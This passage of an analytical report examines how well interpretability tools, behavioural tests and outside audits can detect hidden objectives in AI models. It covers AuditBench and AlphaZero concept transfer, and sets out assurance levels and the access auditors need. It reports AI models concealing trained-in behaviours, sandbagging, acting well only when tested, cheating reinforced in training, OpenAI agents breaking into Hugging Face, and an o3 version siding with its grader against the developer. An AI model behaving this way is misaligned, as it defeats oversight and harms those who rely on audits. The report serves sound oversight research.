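Planted properties may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a small and readable part of what the model represents. A fault that emerges over months of ordinary training may be more spread out. But planted properties can also be harder to find, because researchers train the models to hide them. In AuditBench, average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which kind most resembles a model with a natural fault.

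Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on simple rules in a small model are unlikely to solve harder problems in real audits. This is reasonable for the gradient methods, but less so for sparse autoencoders. Both Pando and AuditBench used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original models. These autoencoders may have no features for rules the models learned afterwards. A developer who trained an autoencoder on the finished model might get better results, though in the NLA experiment one trained on generic data did not help.

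Larger models also change what a test measures. The small Qwen3-8B dated passages from books better with the help of descriptions of its activations, but Bazzani and Mossing found that the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 dated them far more accurately from the text alone. An internal tool therefore has less hidden knowledge of this kind to uncover.

Prompting has limits too. In a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Prefilling can get a model to write down a secret, but an ability it withholds may never appear in its text. Internal access might help more with finding withheld abilities than it does in Pando, where ten truthful answers already reveal much of the rule.

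### Grading the evidence

Interpretability has few agreed standards for deciding which findings to trust. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same neural network mechanism. A third study concluded that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. Lan and colleagues want researchers to post replications, failed attempts and criticisms on a shared platform, and to use them to develop guidelines for auditors. They also want each claim to have a record of the experiments and assumptions behind it. Their sample guidelines include testing a method on a randomised model, where it ought to fail, and reporting results on random examples as well as favourable ones. These checks would catch many false findings, but they do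 not show how often a method misses something real.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade the method itself, in five tiers:

1. The model is accurate, and the method describes its reasoning faithfully in terms that are useful for the task.
2. Independent experts can check the output, ideally without knowing which items are genuine and which are controls.
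3. The output stays stable under small changes and means the same thing to everyone who uses it.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers.
5. Its output leads to a prediction that a new experiment or trial confirms.

The scheme's main example is iterative random forest, a method that finds interacting genes, among other things. It does well on all five tiers, but this is a weak test because the scheme's principles came from developing that method. The scheme is still useful for language models. Auditing games provide the known answers required at the fourth tier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found mistranslated training data after NLA descriptions pointed to it. Meeting the fifth tier would take something like this, repeated often enough to rule out luck.

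### What a certifier could claim

An outside certifier can make a strong claim when an inspection finds something and a separate test confirms it. Suppose an NLA description suggests that a model favours one country. The certifier can ask the model about many policy disputes and measure the bias directly. The evidence is then the model's behaviour, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the description was reliable.

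A claim that a model has no hidden behaviour is much harder to support. Write $\pi$ for the probability, before the audit, that the model has one, and $s$ for the share of such behaviours that the audit catches. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

If $\pi$ is 10%, an audit with $s$ at 58%, the rate for AuditBench's best tool, lowers it to about 4.5%. With $s$ at 22%, the average on the hardest models, it falls only to about 8%. Both figures assume that natural behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones. Repeating the audit helps less than the formula implies, because agents tend to miss the same behaviours each time. For example, the agent with only chat access found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17.

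The certifier would also need to know how often an audit wrongly finds a problem in a sound model. AuditBench does not measure this, since every model in it had a planted behaviour and the agent was not penalised for making nine wrong guesses.

For now, a certificate based on internal inspection could state which tools the auditors used, which models those tools had been tested on, what share of planted behaviours they had found in those models, and that they found nothing in the model being certified. It should also give the share found by prompting alone, so that a buyer does not credit the inspection with findings that auditors could have made without the tools.

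## Turning a model's knowledge into claims people can check

Researchers can test some of the claims they extract from a model without using the model, because the claims are about the world. For example, Delavari and colleagues found that men's retinal vessels have more branches than women's. Anyone with enough retinal photographs can check this by counting the branches, and the result won't depend on how good the researchers' network was. This suggests that researchers can work around a model's opacity by extracting something it has learned, restating it in a form people can use, and testing the restatement on evidence that did not come from the model.

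The last step matters most because a researcher can read a model's activations correctly and still arrive at a false claim if the model learned a shortcut. A misreading may also happen to produce a true claim.

### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed a demanding standard for restating a model's knowledge. He distinguished three grades of learning, described in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025). A weak learner improves at a task as it sees more data. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in symbols that a person can read. An ultra-strong learner must teach a person to perform the task better.

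*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) measures people's comprehension by how accurately they judge cases they have not seen. Ai and colleagues write the criterion as

$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h$$

where $\tau_{ex}$ is the average score on new cases of people who studied the machine's explanation, and $\tau_h$ is the average score of a separate group who studied only examples. The machine qualifies if $E_{ex}$ is reliably above zero. The separate group is necessary because people improve with practice. Delavari's ophthalmologists improved after teaching and practice together, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

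Even a positive $E_{ex}$ does not rule out a shortcut. Someone who learned about the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays would have scored better on new X-rays from the same sources, so the new cases need to come from other sources.

Ai and colleagues credit Muggleton and colleagues with first demonstrating ultra-strong learning, in 2018. Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020), people learned simple two-player games, and those given explanations that overstepped a "cognitive window" did significantly worse than those who learned alone. Roughly, an explanation oversteps the window when following it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided.

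Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could explain a program's learned rules in plain English. The program had learned rules for choosing the most informative test of a faulty electrical circuit. For example, if the fault could be in any of eight places, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven gives 0.54 bits on average. Language models wrote the explanations, and other language models graded them. On two tasks from earlier studies, the grading models rated these explanations higher than the hand-written ones that had succeeded in teaching people.

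Then 144 people learned the circuit task, 40 from examples alone, 62 with the language models' explanations and 42 with short explanations by experts. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related puzzles. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, only the experts' explanations helped with circuits. That comparison was exploratory and needs repeating. But a language model's approval of an explanation seems to be poor evidence that anyone will learn from it.

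The program in this study learned explicit logical rules, so nobody had to extract them from a network first, as is necessary with an opaque model.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its network, although the program had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) later looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack.

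AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with lines it considered and rejected. They represented a concept as a list of numbers $v$, as long as the activation at one layer, and found it by solving

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

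Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. The product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present, so the inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every point. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequalities are reversed. The norm $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and keeping it small makes most of them zero, which removes whatever the concept doesn't need. Setting every entry of $v$ to zero would satisfy the inequalities as written, so the calculation also has to exclude that solution. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

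To find advanced ideas, the team chose positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This produced many candidate concepts, including some that were familiar and some that were useful in only one position. Two filters removed most of the candidates.

One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The team collected positions that fitted the concept and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full program in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

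The other filter tested for novelty. The team ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, though a human player may still know it.

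Four of the world's top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
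| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version's stated gain of 6 percentage points also fits 16 puzzles better than 15.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

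Together the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept is one observation, an average gain of that size with eight rises and two falls gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be real, but it is much less certain than reported.

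Schut and colleagues also describe no control group of players. They used random positions as a comparison for the AI student, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines from such positions. The players may therefore have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely in players who look for unobvious moves all the time. Without a control group, the study does not meet Michie's criterion.

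A more basic problem is that a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's own move. What the players were taught also came from AlphaZero, so the scores measure how closely they came to agree with it. Agreement with AlphaZero is usually a good sign in chess, but KataGo was superhuman at Go and still misjudged a whole family of positions. A better test would be to have a different chess program judge the players' moves, or to play the positions out.

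The grandmasters studied example puzzles, and nobody put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. If the players did learn something, much of it passed from the model to them as tacit knowledge.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In medicine, claims drawn from a model can be checked against data from patients. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on such fragments and other human DNA, including methyl groups, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using a blood sample. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in 2026, describes an attempt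 to find out how the classifier did this. Goodfire sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits commercially if the attempt succeeds.

Probes showed that the activations encoded both the length of each fragment and its pattern of methyl groups. To see which of these the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all of which correlated strongly with fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methyl groups.

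Goodfire then built a test that does not use Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates. It drew 100 random samples from its training group of 81 people and kept the 11 candidates that proved useful in at least 90 of the samples. A logistic regression turns these 11 into a probability of disease, which any laboratory with the sequencing data could calculate.

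Goodfire reports the result as an AUROC, also called the AUC, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of patients that a test catches against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

On 25 people from a different study, the AUROC was 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.95, so the test could be excellent or barely better than guessing. If 12 of the 25 had the disease, there would be 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the test ranked about 122 of them correctly. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08.

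Goodfire put two established kinds of measurement through the same selection process. On the 25 people, the one based on methyl groups scored 0.55 (interval 0.29 to 0.79), and the one based on which cells the DNA came from scored 0.54 (0.31 to 0.78). Goodfire concludes that fragment length carries over better to new groups. This is the most likely reading, but with only 25 people the intervals overlap so much that a larger sample could easily change the order.

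Goodfire also tested its final classifier, which combines all three kinds of measurement, on a Parkinson's dataset. It scored 0.51, and Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that failed because the data came from a new laboratory would score about the same. Goodfire's explanation would be more convincing if the classifier also detected Alzheimer's patients in samples from the laboratory that handled the Parkinson's samples.

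Fragment length may also be a shortcut. Goodfire says its analysis shows what drives the model's predictions but cannot show whether those features reflect the disease or how the data was collected. For example, the patients' DNA might have broken down differently if staff had left their samples standing longer than the others. This risk is lower because patients and healthy people in the training group were similar in age and sex, and because Goodfire used each measure's rank within a person instead of its raw value. The 25 people in the test group also came from a study with different sample handling, so a quirk of the first study is a less likely explanation, though both studies could share a bias.

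Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way. Testing about 100 people would halve the width of the interval. Another team could run the test on its own patients, without access to Pleiades and without trusting Goodfire's reading of it. The test would show whether the claim about fragment length holds and doctors can use it, regardless of whether Pleiades actually relies on fragment length.

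### Proofs that a computer can check

People can check a proof no matter what produced it, but a model can write a fluent argument with one false step, and a specialist may need days to find that step. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems written by mathematicians. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

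With formal proof, a computer does most of the checking. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program checks each one. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as $2j$ and $2k$ and shows that their sum is $2(j+k)$. The check is the same whether a student or a language model wrote the proof.

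OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, presents ten results from an early version of its model Astra. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. If Lean's checker accepts a formal proof, the reader can be almost certain that the formal statement is true, even without understanding how Astra works.

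People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. If someone mistakenly defined "even" as "divisible by four", the proof about sums would still pass, with $4j$ and $4k$ in place of $2j$ and $2k$, but it would prove a different statement. A specialist has to read the definitions, which usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

Lean does not check whether a result is new, either. According to Scientific American, experts who read the August manuscripts in detail found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. The proofs may be sound, but the complaint makes them weaker evidence of what Astra can discover by itself.

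The checker certifies the ten theorems, but we also learn little from them about how often the model succeeds. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not report how many problems it had tried without reaching a solution. Ten successes in ten attempts would suggest a much more reliable model than ten in a thousand.

If a developer released hundreds of manuscripts and formalised only some of them, readers could rely on the formalised ones once someone had checked the definitions. The rest would need expert referees, and each specialty has few of them.

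### What a rule leaves out

This approach depends on whether people can check the restated claim without relying on the model. A mathematician can run a proof checker, a chess player can play the position out, and a doctor can follow new patients to see who develops the disease. A claim about a policy's effect over 30 years is much harder to check, because the answer comes late and many other things will have changed. The approach also does not apply to a claim that a model has no hidden objective, because that claim is about the model itself and there is nothing else to test it on.

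Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models pass on their knowledge to people through conversation, adapting to what each learner already understands. They expect this to miss some behaviour of deceptive models and think other methods may suit safety audits better. They also warn that the teaching will be hard to evaluate, since every learner has a different conversation. Michie's criterion would still apply if enough learners and a control group took the same test afterwards.

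A successful restatement may still capture only part of what the model knows, as the gap between Delavari's ophthalmologists and Poplin's models suggests. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. These layers may hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, but if they don't, a description of the network's play in ordinary chess terms will miss much of what makes it good.

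The test that Alur and colleagues used on emergency doctors could help measure this loss. For the blood test, a researcher could pair patients with healthy people who have nearly the same values on all 11 measures and see whether the classifier built on Pleiades still tells them apart. If it reliably did, a hospital would have to choose between a simple test that anyone can check and a more accurate model that nobody can fully explain.

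A rule leaves out some knowledge, including when to apply it. Chess teachers tell beginners not to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nearly always good advice. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice broke this rule and left White better off because Black's pawn had moved one square. If the pawn had still been on its starting square, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

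## Outside audits and the access they need

An outsider can test a claim about eyes or chess without the developer's help, but cannot count training runs a company has not announced. Checking how a developer trained a model, what its safety tests found or whether the model has a hidden objective requires weights and records that the developer holds. In an audit, an independent party examines such material and reports to people who cannot see it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of the most capable models should both verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against outside standards.

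### One review from start to finish

An audit starts with a claim to check and a standard to judge it by. The company then gives the auditor access, and the auditor gathers evidence, forms an opinion and publishes it. Finally, someone has to follow up on the findings. A 2026 review of Anthropic by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, included most of these steps.

METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It could measure this without a standard, but would have needed one to judge whether the speed was acceptable. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. That was her reading of the report and the policy,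 and Anthropic planned to publish its own assessment.

METR had access for about 11 weeks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said this included benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff using the best internal model also said they were about 12 times as productive, but this is much weaker evidence because it came from informal polls and interviews. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes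 that METR's team disagreed internally on some points.

METR published the report on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. METR's earlier review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had fewer such gaps. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Outsiders can therefore assess most of the reasoning in the earlier report, but have to trust METR for parts of the later one.

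A company can also limit what the auditor investigates. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed what the agents had said to one another from about 1,300 transcripts. But MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The researchers therefore had no mandate to check OpenAI's own account, which was that complex cheating had become more common during a training run behind the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it.

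### What each kind of access adds

Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe them roughly as follows:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, or black-box | The model's answers to prompts | Showing that the model can do something, or sometimes does |
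| Outside-the-box | Documents, such as descriptions of the design and training data | Choosing better tests, and comparing the company's account with the results |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as activations or gradients, under restrictions | Running probes and tracing which parts of an input affected the answer |
| White-box | All the weights, the training data and the training process | Retraining the model to bring out withheld abilities, and comparing it before and after safety training |

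This scheme counts access to activations alone as grey-box, which splits what researchers often call white-box access in two. Seth and Sankarapu rank the four levels from least to most invasive and add a fifth, "state-embedded" access, for officials with legal powers to inspect, as in China. The ranking is misleading because the fifth level describes who is looking rather than what they can see, and because documents are sometimes at least as useful as activations. In the 2025 auditing game, the investigators' successes depended heavily on searching the training data.

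More access also means more people could leak or steal the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) therefore discuss both the case for going beyond black-box tests and the security that remote evaluations need.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What it should catch | What it could still miss |
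|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with the option of switching off safety filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of training logs, full safety documentation, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
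| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

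The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. For example, a public chatbot might be well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions is not. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so an audit limited to released products would not have covered it. METR reached a similar view from its own work, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic reviews of a company much more promising than assessments of a single model at release.

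The columns on what each level catches list expectations, not measured detection rates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 with enough investment.

The paper on the AAL framework lists METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's contributors work at METR, so this is not an independent judgment, but the claim is modest. The paper came out before METR's larger reviews. The 11-week study of Anthropic was as long as an AAL-2 audit and had some of the same access, but it addressed a narrow question about speed. AAL-2 also requires auditors to repeat a sample of the company's tests, examine how it makes safety decisions and confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. AAL-1 is therefore the highest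 level that the framework's creators have said any audit has reached.

### Two models with the same test record

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective, or that anything else is absent from it. A model that conceals such an objective during testing gives the same answers as a model without one, so an auditor cannot use the answers to tell them apart. Evaluation awareness makes this a practical worry, because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during tests.

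Probability theory makes the argument more precise. Let $H$ mean that the model has a hidden objective and $R$ that its test record is clean. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

If every model with a hidden objective could conceal it perfectly, a clean record would be equally likely whether or not a model had one. The first fraction on the right would equal 1, and testing would not change the odds.

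One reply is that a clean record is still evidence, because some such models would slip up. Seth and Sankarapu consider a version of this reply, that good tests can put a limit on the risk, as they do in aviation. They answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet, while nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models.

The reply is right that behaviour counts as evidence, but behavioural tests can only lower the probability of a hidden objective so far. Suppose again that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective before testing, and that 20% of models with one could conceal it from every behavioural test. Even if testing catches all the others and never flags a sound model, the same calculation as for internal inspections gives a model that passes about a 2.2% chance of having a hidden objective. More tests of the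 same kind cannot lower that figure. It falls below 0.1% only if fewer than one in 100 models with a hidden objective could conceal it. Nobody knows the true share, and it may rise as models become more capable. Behavioural testing can therefore justify less worry about a hidden objective, but it can't show that the risk is negligible unless there are other grounds for thinking the share is tiny.

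Seth and Sankarapu concede that internal methods cannot yet close this gap alone. They cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be deceptive, for the same reason that most of the sepsis alerts were false.

One proposed pilot combines a probe, an experiment that alters the relevant activations, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three and publish the result even if it failed. The three methods may have different weaknesses, which would make agreement between them more convincing. But the pilot accepts only claims that a model reliably does something testable, such as refusing detailed requests for help with biological weapons. It would not directly test the claim that a model has no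 hidden objective, for which behavioural evidence is weakest, according to the proposal.

An auditor could also compare how two models arrived at the same record. Apollo Research argues that a tendency to scheme might appear partway through training and then disappear from view before the final version. According to MINT Research, Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, inspect the training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo has already tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the system grading it, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This shows that a tendency can change greatly within one run, but not that training later hid it.

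### Whether laws ask for more than auditors can check

Seth and Sankarapu also reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the access needed to verify its safety claims with the access outside evaluators usually have, and called the difference the audit gap. They found none whose claims outsiders could fully check. Singapore's AI Verify came closest because it mostly concerns properties anyone can retest, such as bias and robustness.

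Seth and Sankarapu coded the entries themselves and checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. Some of the ratings are hard to follow. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier developers, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act have the same code for access, yet SB 53 has the worst rating and Article 55 a middling one. The ratings differ because Seth and Sankarapu think the two laws assume different things. By their own account, SB 53 explicitly requires developers to describe how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They infer that a meaningful description would have to show that the model has no hidden objectives.

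That inference is open to dispute, as Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge. A legislature may want a company to document a careful process because it knows that nobody can prove the outcome. On that reading, the law does not demand impossible evidence, but officials and the public could still mistake a completed report for proof that the model is safe. They recommend that laws say what each kind of evidence can establish, which makes sense on either reading.

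### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

Even a thorough audit is of little use to customers if the company then deploys a different model. The quickest check is to compare hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an auditor can record the hash of the audited weights and compare it with the hash of the file the company later puts into service. But a dishonest company could show the auditor one file and run another, and the hash does not cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model, which also affect its behaviour.

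Auditors can compare the models' answers instead. If each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, then by the rule of three, 300 random prompts will probably reveal a difference that affects 1% of prompts. Finding a difference that affects one prompt in a million takes about three million. The comparison can therefore catch the replacement of a whole model, but it is likely to miss a planted trigger.

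A secure enclave provides stronger evidence. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code it has loaded. Each party can check the attestation before releasing the key to its own data.

In August 2026, AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, reported using this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google could not see the test questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. Both had to approve the code before the test ran, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a second test, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran with its own questions. Keeping the questions secret also stops a developer from training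 on them.

Parts of the code were trade secrets, so the plan was to hide those parts but restrict them to a list of approved operations, none of which could send the questions out over a network. MINT Research reports that restricting some of Google's code this way proved too much work, so AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting all of the code. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. The test therefore protected better against ordinary leaks than against a determined attempt by Google to cheat.

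Encryption added less than 5% to the computing required, according to measurements by the chip's maker, NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. The model fitted on one chip, and larger models will need enclaves that span many chips. The pilot showed that the method works, but AVERI published no safety score, so the public learned nothing about Gemini's safety. An attestation covers only the computer that produced it. To show that customers get the audited model, Google would have to run its public service on attested hardware too.

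A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a company prove, without revealing the weights, that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer. Generating the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so it is impractical for routine use with large language models. Seth and Sankarapu treat the role of such proofs in audits as an open question. Even a perfect proof would show only which model gave the answer, so the auditor would still have to judge whether the answer was safe.

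### Who pays the auditor and who checks them

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed after accounting fraud, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditing could easily have the same problem, because there are so few frontier developers that an auditor who offends one of them loses a large part of the market.

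Refusing fees reduces this pressure but does not remove it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments but that companies have given it access and free use of their models. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits to use their models, including from Google DeepMind. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) adds that current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies have donated to AVERI. Both organisations also need companies to keep granting them access, and a developer that disliked a report could decline the next review without breaking any contract.

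Brundage has suggested paying for audits from a pooled industry fund, or a rule that companies may pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. Either would make an auditor's next job depend less on giving a favourable opinion. At AAL-3, he and his colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. They also warn of an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less. Treating an AAL-1 opinion as proof that a company had hidden nothing would be the same mistake.

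### What the law requires in December 2026

Few laws yet require an outside audit of an AI developer, and the main ones take effect later:

| Measure | Whom it covers | What someone must check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed sensitive uses or regulated products | Risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security | Duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
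| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance, through yearly independent audits with a public summary | Signed in July 2026; audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | People who audit AI for compliance with state law | The auditors' registration, independence and reporting | Signed in September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
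| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, through an external auditor | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | The company's work, through outside evaluators based inside it | Made in September 2026; voluntary |

An amendment described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) postponed the original EU dates. For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the EU's check, called a conformity assessment, themselves. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed one. The EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to giving qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

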